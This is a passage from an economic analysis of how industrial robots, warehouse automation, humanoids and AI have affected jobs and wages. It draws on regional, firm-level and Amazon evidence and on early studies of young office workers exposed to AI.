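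Cheap labour would lose its value well before that. A $20,000 robot that lasts ten years costs about $2,600 a year at 5 per cent interest, before electricity and repairs. It couldn't profitably replace one garment worker who earns $1,500 a year. If it worked three shifts and replaced three workers, it would cost under $900 a year per worker replaced, and a clothing company could put the robots anywhere, including near its customers. An American who earned $40,000 for similar work would lose far more pay, but her government could tax the income of the country's many robot owners.

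Poor countries might still attract robots, since a factory that needs no skilled staff can go almost anywhere. The robots would raise these countries' output but not necessarily their income, because foreign owners would receive the profits. About 1 per cent of world output already flows from poorer to richer countries each year as net income on investments, roughly three times what rich countries give in development aid.

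Natural resources would help some of them. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf because of its oil. But owners of natural resources receive only about 5 per cent of the world's income, and foreigners own around half of South Africa's natural resources. Trammell and Patel expect this share of income to rise eventually, if robots become so numerous that land and minerals run short, though perhaps not for a long time.

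If many companies can make a good robot, competition will reduce their profits, and customers will get most of the benefit. Trammell and Patel give the example of railways, which did more for people who bought and sold goods than for the railway owners. A poor country could gain in the same way from cheap robots that farm, build houses or care for the sick, if its people or government had the money to buy them.

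## Studies of industrial robots across countries and regions

Most of what economists know about how industrial robots affect jobs and pay comes from comparing places. They can't simply compare towns that have many robots with towns that have few, because robots are concentrated in factory towns, which have had other troubles, such as competition from Chinese imports. Also, no one knows how many robots most towns have, because the IFR counts them by country and industry.

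### How economists compare regions

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, dealt with both problems in a way that many later studies have copied. They start with each region's mix of industries before robots spread, because the later mix may already reflect what robots did. They then assume that every local industry adopted robots at the same rate as that industry did nationally. The result is the region's exposure, the number of new robots it would be expected to have for every thousand workers. In its simplest form, used for Germany by Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, it is

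exposure = sum over all industries of (industry's share of the region's workers × new robots per thousand workers in that industry nationally)

Suppose two towns have 10,000 workers each. In one, 1,000 of them build cars, and in the other, 1,000 make clothes. Over twenty years, the country's car industry adds 100 robots per thousand workers, roughly what Germany's did, and its clothing industry adds one. The car town's exposure is 10 per cent of 100, or 10 robots per thousand workers, and the clothing town's is 0.1. If the share of people with a job falls by 4 percentage points more in the car town, each additional robot per thousand workers is associated with a fall of about 0.4 points.

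That comparison could still mislead, because carmakers might buy robots when sales are booming and they are also hiring, or when they are in trouble and need to cut costs. Economists therefore predict each industry's robot purchases from what the same industry did in other rich countries. If carmakers in France, Italy and Sweden all bought robots at the same time, the likely reason is that robots had become better at building cars. The economists then compare changes in jobs and pay across hundreds of regions, allowing for differences in age, education, imports and other technology.

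This method can still mislead if the same shock, such as cheap Chinese goods, hits an industry everywhere, because robot purchases abroad will reflect it too. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked for this by adding measures of import competition, offshoring and investment in computers, and their estimates barely changed.

### Productivity in 17 countries

An earlier study, *Robots at work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018), compares industries instead of regions. It covers 17 industrialised countries between 1993 and 2007, and estimates that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour. Over 14 years that makes output per hour about 5 per cent higher. It also finds that robots lowered the prices of the goods produced.

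In the working-paper version of *Robots at Work*, Graetz and Michaels found that wages rose and total hours of work did not change significantly, though they found some evidence that low-skilled and middle-skilled workers lost hours. In their 2015 summary for the World Economic Forum, *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?*, they add that the gains seemed to shrink as industries used more robots.

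A comparison of industries can miss some effects that regional studies include. If a car plant cuts staff and the café across the road closes, the café's lost jobs don't appear in the car industry's figures.

### Job losses in the United States

Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 American commuting zones, areas within which people live and work, between 1990 and 2007, when the country added about one robot per thousand workers. They found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with a job in a zone by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77 per cent, relative to zones without the extra robot. That is about six jobs lost per robot. Some of the lost jobs were in construction, shops and personal services, probably because laid-off factory workers had less to spend.

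Acemoglu and Restrepo's national estimate is smaller. They estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. The effect is smaller nationally because the rest of the country benefits from cheaper goods and from the profits. A comparison between regions can't measure a benefit that every region receives, so they calculated it with an economic model, and the national figures depend on that model as well as on the data. The widely quoted figure of 3.3 jobs lost per robot comes from the national employment estimate. If 60 per cent of people have jobs, a thousand workers correspond to a population of about 1,650, and 0.2 per cent of 1,650 is 3.3.

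MIT's Sloan business school puts the total loss at about 400,000 jobs, or roughly 0.3 per cent of American employment. Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace?* quotes Acemoglu calling the employment effects "fairly major", though he also says people can overstate them.

The loss fell mainly on machinists, assemblers, welders and people who move materials. Men lost more jobs than women. Most of the men's losses were in factories, while most of the women's were outside them. Wages fell in the bottom third of the pay scale and, among workers without a degree, at almost every pay level. Acemoglu and Restrepo were surprised to find no gain even for people with a master's degree or a doctorate.

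The finding holds up under several checks. Areas that were later highly exposed to robots were not already doing worse between 1970 and 1990. The result is the same without Detroit, the most exposed area, and doesn't depend on the car industry, which had 38 per cent of all robots. Other kinds of investment, such as computers and ordinary machinery, had no such negative effect.

The size of the effect is less certain. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extend the period to 2014, the local effect on the employment rate falls from 0.39 to 0.25 percentage points, while the effect on wages grows from 0.77 to 1.13 per cent. For 2000 to 2007 alone, the employment effect is 0.59 points. Their 2017 working paper, *Robots and Jobs*, put the employment effect at 0.18 to 0.34 points.

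### Factories and services in Germany

Germany had far more robots than the United States, and Dauth and colleagues found no overall loss of jobs there. They compared 402 local labour markets between 1994 and 2014, when the average region gained 4.6 robots per thousand workers. Each robot was associated with 1.7 fewer factory jobs and about two more jobs outside factories. The net gain of 0.3 jobs is too small to distinguish from zero.

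Nearly all the new jobs were in business services, which include IT, cleaning and security. Dauth and colleagues suggest that outsourcing may explain some of this. If a factory dismisses its cleaners and hires a cleaning company, factory jobs fall and service jobs rise, even though the amount of cleaning work is the same.

German factories with more robots mostly kept the people they had. Workers in regions more exposed to robots were more likely to stay at their original plant, typically after moving to a different occupation, which tended to pay more. Factories shrank by hiring fewer young people, who went into services instead. Young people in these regions were also more likely to get a degree and less likely to do an apprenticeship. People who had to leave their plant lost a lot of earnings and did not easily recover them, so robots widened the gap between workers who had started out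 alike.

The German results are less certain than they look. Employment tends to change in similar ways in regions with similar industries, so the 402 regions provide much less evidence than 402 independent ones would. When Dauth and colleagues allow for this, the margin of error on the factory job losses almost doubles, and neither those losses nor the service job gains are statistically significant by the usual standard. Economists who measured robot technology from patents instead of robot counts have found that it reduced employment in German regions.

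### Job gains in Japan, losses in China

*Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) uses data that other researchers lacked on the price of robots by type of use. Japan's robot association has recorded these prices since 1978. Welding robots became much cheaper and assembly robots less so, which lowered the price of robots more for carmakers than for electronics firms. The paper uses this difference to compare industries over almost four decades.

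When the price of robots fell by 1 per cent, industries used 1.54 per cent more of them and employed 0.44 per cent more people. Costs fell, firms sold more, and the additional output required more workers than the robots had replaced. In a comparison of regions, one more robot per thousand workers raised employment by 2.2 per cent. Adachi and colleagues estimate that the same increase lowered employment by 1.6 per cent in the United States.

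Differences in method explain part of this gap. When Adachi, Kainuma and colleagues (2019) applied the American study design to Japanese regions, they found no clear effect on total employment but an increase in factory jobs. The Japanese evidence therefore ranges from neutral to strongly positive.

China installs more robots than the rest of the world put together, but the best-known studies cover other countries. One of the main studies of China is *How Do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?*, in which Osea Giuntella, Yi Lu and Tianyi Wang followed the same households over several years. People whose exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between places, were 7.5 per cent less likely to have a job and earned 9 per cent less per hour. Those who kept their jobs worked 14 per cent longer. Less educated workers lost most, and some older workers retired early.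 Families kept up their spending partly by borrowing 10 per cent more.

### Why the results differ

Countries that are short of workers can use robots to fill vacancies, which displaces nobody. ITIF (2021), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, summarises the suggestion that Japan's results reflect strong demand for robots caused by its postwar labour shortage. Acemoglu and Restrepo likewise attribute Europe's lead over the United States in robots largely to faster ageing. A low unemployment rate in a country with many robots is therefore weak evidence of the robots' effect, since the shortage of workers may have come first.

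Chrystalla Kapetaniou and Christopher Pissarides argue in *Productive Robots and Industrial Employment* that countries with strong research and innovation systems gain more productivity from robots, export more and so need more workers at home, while countries with weak systems mostly replace workers. RIETI, a Japanese government research institute, points out that Japan also had the advantage of making its own robots.

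Exports can't protect all workers, however. If robots help a German car plant take orders away from an Italian one, some of the harm falls on Italian workers, whom a study of German regions leaves out. Countries can't all gain jobs by taking sales from one another, so exports would be a much weaker source of new jobs if every country had more robots than people.

The German result may depend on the car industry, which sold its additional output around the world. Dauth and colleagues found similar factory job losses from robots inside and outside the industry, but the service jobs that made up for them came from regions where carmakers used robots.

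Labor institutions probably play a part as well. In German regions where more workers belonged to unions, robots were associated with about a third as many lost factory jobs as in regions with weaker unions. Unions and works councils can make dismissals costly, which gives firms a reason to retrain workers instead. However, the margins of error for the two groups of regions overlap widely, and the regions may differ in other ways.

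Some of the disagreement may come from how economists choose and publish results. Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2025), in *Robots and wages*, collected 2,468 estimates from 55 papers and found that the average effect of robots on wages was close to zero. They found little sign overall that economists favoured positive or negative results, though in studies of the United States they seemed to favour negative ones. The average effect on employment across pooled studies is also near zero after a correction for this kind of bias.

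This makes the American losses less certain but doesn't show that they are wrong. We would also expect an average near zero if robots helped workers in some places and hurt them in others, though Jurkat and colleagues found no economically significant wage effect for any group of countries or workers. The 2,468 estimates are not independent, because each paper contributes about 45 on average and many of the papers use the same IFR counts.

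### Speed, place and who loses

Robots have spread slowly enough for much of the adjustment to happen through retirement. Dauth and colleagues' estimates imply that robots removed between 2 and 3 per cent of German factory jobs over twenty years. If people work for about 40 years, one in forty retires each year, so a factory could lose that share of its jobs in about a year without dismissing anybody. Under Musk's forecast, retirement would remove about a quarter of today's workers in ten years, while a billion of his robots would do more work than all of today's workers do now. Most of the adjustment would then have to come from people losing their existing jobs.

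The losses were also concentrated near the robots. The American estimates imply that the local job loss was about twice the net national loss, because the benefits of cheaper cars are spread across the country. In Germany, the most exposed places were Wolfsburg, Ingolstadt and Dingolfing-Landau, where Volkswagen, Audi and BMW have plants. Humanoids that could work in shops, kitchens and care homes would not be confined to factory towns, so displaced workers might find it harder to get new jobs by moving or switching to services.

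The people who lost out were low-paid and manual workers in the United States, less educated and older workers in China, and young people in Germany. The young Germans never got the factory jobs they would otherwise have had, so a count of layoffs would not include them.

### Stretching the estimates

Scaling these estimates up to a world with more robots than people gives absurd results. One robot for every living person would mean about 2,400 per thousand workers. The table shows the results at 1,000 per thousand workers.

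| Study and outcome | One more robot per 1,000 workers | 1,000 more, if the effect stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo, US employment rate | −0.2 points | −200 points |
| Dauth and colleagues, German factory jobs | −0.47% | −470% |
| Dauth and colleagues, all German jobs | +0.07% (about zero) | +70% |
| Adachi and colleagues, Japanese employment | +2.2% | +2,200% |

The American and Japanese estimates can't be extrapolated to a world with one robot per worker. At the American rate, a fall of 0.2 percentage points in the employment rate for each additional robot per thousand workers, employment would fall by 200 points. An employment rate of 60 per cent would reach zero at 300 robots per thousand workers. At the Japanese rate, a 2.2 per cent rise in employment for each additional robot per thousand workers, employment would rise by 2,200 per cent, giving Japan about one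 and a half billion workers in a country of some 123 million people.

If each robot took 0.42 per cent off the remaining wage, a thousand robots would reduce wages to about 1.5 per cent of their original level. That result is possible, unlike a wage below zero, but it is just as unfounded.

All the estimates come from small increases in the number of robots. The United States added one robot per thousand workers during the period studied, and the average increase in Germany was under five. The estimates may not hold for even moderately larger increases. South Korea has roughly 15 industrial robots per thousand workers across all industries, which at the American rate should have lowered its employment rate by 3 points. Its employment rate has instead risen since 2000. Other changes, such as more women taking jobs, could be hiding a loss, but nothing suggests that the American estimate applies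 everywhere.

The effect of automation on wages can also change direction. In the Korinek-Suh economy with ten machines for each worker, wages rise to a peak and then collapse. An economist who measured the effect before the peak would correctly report that automation raises wages, but would have no warning of the collapse. Industrial robots do only a few tasks, such as welding, painting and lifting, so we can learn very little about that later stage from studies of them.

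The estimates are more useful for small changes close to what the economists observed. American factories installed about 38,500 robots in 2025. If none of them replaced an old robot, a loss of 3.3 jobs per robot would come to about 127,000 jobs, less than 0.1 per cent of the country's total.

### What the robot makers conclude

Robot makers, who have a stake in the findings, interpret this research in the International Federation of Robotics' *The Impact of Robots* (2026).

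IFR accepts that robots displace workers from some tasks, but argues that higher productivity and new kinds of work make up for it. It describes the effects as positive or neutral in Japan and Germany and mixed in the United States, and attributes the difference to labour shortages, demand, retraining and exposure to trade. Most of this is a fair summary, and the claim that robots have not lowered overall wages on net fits what Jurkat and colleagues found.

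Its choice of evidence is more one-sided. The reference list includes a study of French firms by Acemoglu, Restrepo and a colleague, but not Acemoglu and Restrepo's American study, the best-known evidence of harm. The paper also credits automation with over 10 million additional jobs in the European Union between 1999 and 2010, but that estimate covers all technology that takes over routine tasks, which in those years mostly meant computers.

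IFR also cites the World Economic Forum's forecast that the world will gain 78 million jobs by 2030. The forecast is based on a survey of employers and covers every major trend, including population growth and the shift to clean energy. The forecast for robots and autonomous systems alone, from the same survey, is a net loss of about 5 million jobs.

Robots and steam each raised productivity by about 0.35 percentage points a year, but steam did so for roughly four times as long, so its total contribution was about four times as large. The paper's claim that robots matched steam's productivity gains in a quarter of the time is therefore true only of the yearly gains.

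IFR criticises forecasts of job losses for assuming that firms will automate whatever they can, even where it doesn't pay. The objection is reasonable, and the slow spread of robots supports it. But IFR also sees "no reason to believe" that the effect on employment will be much different in future, even though it expects AI and humanoids to open up new uses for robots. Its evidence comes from machines that it describes as good at routine work but poor at work that needs adaptability, intuition and dexterity, and humanoid makers are trying to overcome those limits.

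## Studies of firms and workplaces that installed robots

Regional studies infer robot use from the local mix of industries, so they can't show which firms bought robots or how those firms changed. Economists have since linked robot purchases to individual firms in several European countries. They usually find that a firm with robots ends up with more staff than similar firms without them, though its industry as a whole can end up with fewer.

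### How a firm gains jobs while its industry loses them

Suppose five firms each employ 100 workers and make 10,000 chairs a year. One firm buys robots and needs 30 per cent fewer workers per chair. It cuts its price, and its sales rise to 16,000 chairs. Of the 6,000 extra chairs, 2,000 go to people who would not otherwise have bought one, and 4,000 go to customers of the four rivals.

The firm with robots now needs 112 workers. Its rivals together make 36,000 chairs, down from 40,000, and need 360 workers. Employment in the industry has fallen from 500 to 472, although the only firm with robots has been hiring.

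Comparing the robot firm with its rivals would also exaggerate its growth. It has 24 per cent more staff than the average rival, but about half of that gap arose because the rivals shrank.

If all five firms bought the same robots and cut their prices equally, none could take sales from the others. They would have to sell 43 per cent more chairs in total to keep 500 workers. The experience of early adopters is therefore a poor guide to an economy in which every firm has robots.

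### Firm records from four countries

*Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) used a yearly survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers that has included questions about robots since 1990. Firms that adopted robots by 1998 had over 50 per cent more jobs in 2016 than in 1998, while firms that never used them had lost over 20 per cent. Robots did not cause much of that difference, because the adopters were already larger and more productive. Koch and colleagues therefore gave more weight to non-adopters that had resembled the adopters beforehand, which reduced the estimated gain in jobs to about 10 per cent.

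In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) used customs records, tax files, a government survey and robot suppliers' client lists to identify French manufacturers that bought robots. Only 598 of 55,390 did so between 2010 and 2015, but they employed a fifth of all factory workers.

Denmark imports nearly all its industrial robots, so Humlum's *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (2021) could identify buyers from customs records. He compared 454 of these buyers with firms in the same industry that had similar sales and spent a similar share of their wage bill on production workers. The average adopter spent about $600,000 on robots, and 70 per cent of adopters bought them all in a single year.

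In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) linked Dutch import records to employees' tax records, so they could follow people as well as firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had imported more than about €2,500 worth of robots, a low threshold, and found 218 adopters between 2009 and 2020. The table shows how adopters changed relative to comparable firms.

| Country | Output | Labour employed | Labour's share of output |
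|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | +20 to 25% | +10% (jobs) | −5 to 7 points |
| France | +20% | +11% (hours) | −4.3 points |
| Denmark | +20% | +8% (wage bill) | about a tenth lower |
| Netherlands | +15% | +4% (hours) | −4.6 points |

Output grew faster than employment in all four countries, so the labour share fell at the robot firms even while they hired. None of the four studies can fully rule out that some firms bought robots because they had just won a large order, in which case they would have grown anyway.

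The French study also found that employment at rival firms fell by 2.5 per cent for every 10 percentage points of their market that belonged to robot adopters. Adopters' growth added 0.7 per cent to industry employment and rivals' losses took away 3.9 per cent, for a net fall of 3.2 per cent. The estimate for rivals is imprecise, and the data are consistent with a fall of 0.4 to 4.6 per cent for each 10 points. The net figure leaves out jobs that other industries may have gained because factory goods became cheaper.

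In Spanish industries where firms with robots made half of the sales, Koch and colleagues estimate that the other firms lost 10 per cent of their jobs. This is similar to the 12.5 per cent that the French estimate would imply. Spanish firms without robots were also more likely to close.

### Which workers gain and lose

Danish firms that adopted robots cut their total pay to production workers, such as assemblers and welders, by 20 per cent, and spent more on technicians, engineers and researchers. Using a model of the whole economy, Humlum estimated that robots raised real wages by 0.8 per cent on average and by 3.3 per cent for technical workers, but lowered them by 5.4 per cent for factory production workers.

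Older production workers lost the most, because younger ones have time to train for another occupation. Humlum estimates that the wage loss for production workers would have been eight times as large if nobody had been able to switch. Workers can switch because industrial robots do so few jobs, and a robot that could do most manual work would remove many of their alternatives.

The Dutch records show a similar split among employees of robot firms. Hourly pay fell by 5.4 per cent for manual workers in routine jobs and rose by 3.4 per cent for everyone else. But firms that later bought robots already employed people with higher earning power in the jobs that robots don't do. When Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen followed the same individuals over time, the gain shrank to 1.5 per cent. The loss shrank to about 1 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Routine workers still fell 2.3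 per cent behind colleagues in the same firm.

The Spanish results are milder. Koch and colleagues found no job losses for any type of worker, including the low-skilled, at firms that adopted robots. *Robots and firms*, VoxEU's summary of the study, adds that the average wage did not change.

These studies provide little evidence about people who lost their jobs. The Dutch sample includes workers for only one year after they become unemployed, and strict dismissal rules may have delayed some job losses beyond that. The comparisons of existing employees also leave out people whom firms with robots never hired, like the young Germans who missed out on factory jobs.

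### Amazon's warehouses

Wilkins (2026) reports in *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots* that Amazon has over a million robots and over 1.5 million full-time and part-time employees, or about two robots for every three people. Koetsier (2026), in *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*, guesses that there may be as many as 1.5 million robots, which would bring the company close to having more robots than employees.

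Most of Amazon's robots only move things. According to *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (仲庆元, 2026), just a few thousand are arms that can pick up a product or parcel, though Amazon plans to more than double that number in 2026. The carriers date from 2012, when Amazon bought Kiva, whose low wheeled robots slide under a set of shelves and bring it to a worker. Employees now stand at a station and pick items all day instead of walking the aisles.

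Vulcan, Amazon's newest arm, has a sense of touch and is meant to take over picking from the highest and lowest shelves, where people need a ladder or have to stoop. In early 2025 it made 4,690 of the 5,157 picks it attempted, or 91 per cent. But for about 19 per cent of requests the software couldn't find a way to make the pick and passed them to a person, so Vulcan completed only about 73 per cent of all requests. Each failure can also mean an extra trip for the whole set of shelves, so a robot that fails a quarter of the time saves less than three quarters of the work.

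The change in tasks has affected injuries. Researchers writing in *ILR Review* in 2025 found that severe injuries were 40 per cent less common at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its traditional ones, while minor injuries were 77 per cent more common. According to IT之家's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026), the researchers also read Reddit posts in which employees described the robotic sites as easier on the body but more mentally draining, because the work is faster and more repetitive. These findings fit the redesign of the job, since pickers lift and reach more often when they don't walk.

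A coalition of unions, the Strategic Organizing Center, found higher overall injury rates at Amazon's robotic sites between 2017 and 2020. Amazon calls such findings flawed and out of date. According to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026), the company says its worldwide rate of recorded injuries has fallen by 43 per cent since 2019, and its rate of injuries that keep people off work by 70 per cent. Those figures could well be right, but they combine all sites, so they don't show whether robots made the work safer.

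Hiring is harder to judge. In October 2025 the New York Times reported on internal Amazon plans to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people it would otherwise need in the United States by 2027. That is about 13 per cent of its American workforce of almost 1.2 million. Under the plans, robots would replace more than half a million jobs in the longer run (Nusca, 2025, *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots*). Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy. Its robotics chief had earlier called the idea of a battle between robots and people in its warehouses a "myth" (Del Rey, 2025, *Amazon's layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question*).

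Such plans can also fail. Amazon introduced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms, in the same month as the Times report. By February 2026 the company had stopped using the system, according to a note added to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) on its website.

If Amazon's plans succeed, there may be few layoffs. Staff turnover at its warehouses is about twice the industry average, according to an advocacy group cited in Quartz's *Amazon now has 1 million robots*. If half of its American employees left in a year, Amazon would have to hire about 600,000 people to keep the same number of staff, and it could cut 160,000 jobs by not replacing the people who left over about three months.

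The average Amazon site had 670 employees in 2024, the fewest in 16 years, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis reported in Entrepreneur's *Amazon Now Employs Nearly as Many Robots as People in Its Warehouses*. The decline may be partly due to the many small delivery depots Amazon has opened, rather than to robots.

Amazon says its warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, which has ten times the usual amount of robotics, needs 30 per cent more people in maintenance, engineering and similar roles. The Times reported that the site employed about a quarter fewer people overall than it would have without the automation. Both claims can be true. If a conventional warehouse had 2,000 staff, 120 of them in technical roles, these changes would mean 36 more technical jobs but about 500 fewer jobs overall.

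The Times reported that robotics technicians at Shreveport earned at least $24.45 an hour, while most other jobs there started at $19.50. Stenlund's *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (2026) reports that employees at another highly automated site, in Tracy, California, now do more monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting. A senior manager there answered "Who knows?" when a reporter asked whether robots might eventually replace warehouse jobs, including his own (IBTimes UK, *'Who Knows?'*, 2026).

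Visits to a workplace can show how a company regroups tasks after installing robots and which existing staff move into the new roles, but not what happened to the people who left or to those who would have applied for the jobs that no longer exist.

### Factories with almost no one on the floor

Several Chinese factories run with so few people that the owners can turn off the lights. The phone maker Xiaomi opened one in Beijing in 2024. The company says the factory runs around the clock and can assemble ten million phones a year, or about one every three seconds. Machines do the assembly, and the people on site mostly maintain them.

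In 2015 Chinese state media reported that Changying Precision Technology, which makes phone parts in Dongguan, had replaced most of the 650 workers at one plant with robots. Sixty people remained, mostly to watch the machines, and the share of defective parts fell from over 25 per cent to under 5 per cent. Output per person reportedly rose from 8,000 pieces a month to 21,000. If all these numbers were right, total output would have fallen by about three quarters, so at least one of them is probably wrong. The reports did not cover what happened to the other 590 workers.

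The Japanese robot maker Fanuc has had robots building other robots since 2001, and can leave them unsupervised for up to 30 days. The method has spread slowly because it suits products made in huge numbers, with parts that always arrive in the same position. A factory without workers still depends on a lot of human labour, because people elsewhere make many of the parts, write the software and drive the lorries.

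### Nursing homes in Japan

Japanese nursing homes adopted robots because they couldn't find enough staff. The health ministry expects the country to need about 2.7 million care workers in 2040, roughly 570,000 more than it had in 2022. National and local governments subsidise robots that lift residents, help them move around or monitor them at night.

The economists Yong Suk Lee, Toshiaki Iizuka and Karen Eggleston surveyed nursing homes about their robots and staffing. Homes that adopted robots employed more people and had less trouble keeping them. Most of the additional staff were care workers on part-time or other flexible contracts. Care workers spent more of their time on tasks that need human contact, and homes used physical restraints less often. The economists reported in an earlier version of the research that the monthly pay of regular nurses fell, perhaps because they worked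 fewer night shifts.

The link was strongest for monitoring robots, many of which are sensors that alert staff when a resident gets out of bed. These machines save carers from walking the corridors to check on sleeping residents, but they can't help anyone to the toilet. The result applies to robots that take over a small part of a carer's job, in a country where homes would gladly hire more carers.

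Machines that touch or entertain residents have done less well. The anthropologist James Wright watched one care home try out a lifting robot, a robotic seal and a small humanoid. Staff soon stopped using the lifting robot because wheeling it from room to room took too long. The humanoid led exercise sessions, but residents joined in only when a carer stood beside it and repeated its movements. Wright concluded that the robots created more work than they saved.

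### Humanoids at paid work

A few companies now pay for humanoid robots to do ordinary work, though Alexander judged in November 2026 that humanoids are "mostly still performing". He reports that Agility Robotics, which makes the robot Digit, has more than $300 million in committed orders over several years from customers including Amazon, the logistics company GXO and Toyota's Canadian factories.

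Digit's longest-running job is at a GXO warehouse in Georgia, where it has carried plastic crates from wheeled robots to a conveyor since 2024. By November 2025 the robots there had moved 100,000 crates. One person moving a crate every 30 seconds for seven hours a day would take about 120 working days to move that many. People stay out of the area where Digit works, in case it falls.

Figure's robots worked at a BMW plant in South Carolina for about eleven months in 2025, placing sheet-metal parts for a welding machine. Figure reported 1,250 hours of operation and more than 90,000 parts, enough for 30,000 cars. At that rate, the robots placed one car's parts every two and a half minutes, although the task was designed to take 84 seconds. They may have been waiting for the production line part of the time. A full-time employee works more than 1,250 hours in a year.

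UBTech, one of the largest Chinese makers of humanoid robots, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that its factory model was 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality.

A slow robot can make up for its speed by working longer hours, but supervision can use up much of the gain. At 40 per cent of human speed, four robots running 20 hours a day do 32 hours' worth of human work. If one person has to watch them the whole time, the 20 hours of supervision leave a saving of 12 hours, or three per robot. If one person can watch twenty robots, the saving is seven hours per robot.

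## Jobs and pay since AI entered office work

Office workers have worked alongside capable AI since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and their jobs are the closest thing to a preview of how capable robots might affect other jobs. The same kind of AI model now controls robots. Physical Intelligence's π0 and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics each began as a model trained on text and images, like those behind chatbots, and then learned to output movements.

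Software also spreads faster than machines, since someone has to build each machine. Only about 1 per cent of French manufacturers bought a robot between 2010 and 2015. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman Sachs figures showing that by late 2026 a quarter of American workplaces used AI and another 28 per cent expected to within six months. A workplace may count as using AI if one employee drafts emails with it. Even so, four years of office records could contain effects that would take decades to appear with robots.

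### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million Americans, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The three Stanford economists sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, a rating of how far a language model could take over or speed up an occupation's tasks. Software development is highly exposed and cleaning is not.

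Employment in the sample rose by 6 per cent overall after ChatGPT's release, and by 4 per cent in the most exposed group of jobs. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the same exposed jobs grew by about 10 per cent.

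Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Young workers in jobs exposed to AI also became less likely to leave. German factories had adjusted to robots in much the same way.

The decline was also concentrated where people hand whole tasks to AI. Anthropic's published data on the use of its model Claude separates requests to do a task from requests for help with one. In occupations where requests to do a task were one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. Requests for help had no clear effect on employment of young workers and were associated with slightly higher employment of people in their forties.

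A comparison like this can exaggerate the harm if young people move from exposed jobs to other jobs. Suppose 100 would have entered each group, but ten switch from exposed jobs to the others. The totals become 90 and 110, so exposed jobs have 18 per cent fewer young workers than the others, although everybody has work. There is little sign of such a shift here, because young people's employment in the less exposed occupations grew about as fast as older workers'. But total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2 per cent, much less than the 19 per cent figure might suggest.

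### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Remote work may have made firms less willing to train beginners, and students had lost months of normal teaching.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that differ in exposure but are similar in other ways. The table shows how young people's employment changed in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed, at firms whose records go back to 2018.

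| What the comparison holds constant | Relative change, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, partly because the jobs most sensitive to them, such as construction, are among the least exposed to AI. Leaving out technology firms or computer jobs also barely changes the gap.

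Holding education constant halves the gap, and holding all three factors constant leaves a gap too small to distinguish from zero. This result is hard to interpret. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, graduates are exposed to it because of their education, and holding education constant hides part of AI's effect. If the pandemic left graduates less skilled, or employers wanted fewer of them for other reasons, the smaller gap is a better estimate of AI's effect.

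The over-hiring explanation is the hardest to dismiss. By mid-2020, during the pandemic, young people's employment in exposed jobs had risen about 13 points relative to other jobs. That gain had disappeared by November 2022, and relative employment has since fallen another 17 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasonably argue that a correction should have stopped once employment was back to normal. But the trend shows no visible break where AI might have taken over as the cause. The decline averaged roughly 0.45 points a month from mid-2020 to November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 0.4 points a month afterwards.

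The size of the decline also depends on the data source. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups grew by 13 points in ADP's payroll records but by only 2 points in the Census Bureau's large household survey, within the survey's margin of error. The two sources match closely in professional, information and financial services, and differ mostly in education, health and public administration. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, so some young people may have found exposed jobs at small or new companies outside the sample.

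*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a different government survey, the one behind the monthly unemployment rate. It finds that young people's employment in highly exposed jobs fell by roughly an eighth relative to other jobs and to older workers, while the number of young people in those jobs hardly changed. So the relative decline is probably real, but probably smaller nationally than at ADP's clients.

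### Danish workers who use chatbots

The American studies compare occupations that AI could affect. In Denmark, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compared people who actually use chatbots with people who don't. It linked a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official monthly records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 highly exposed occupations, such as accounting, marketing and software development.

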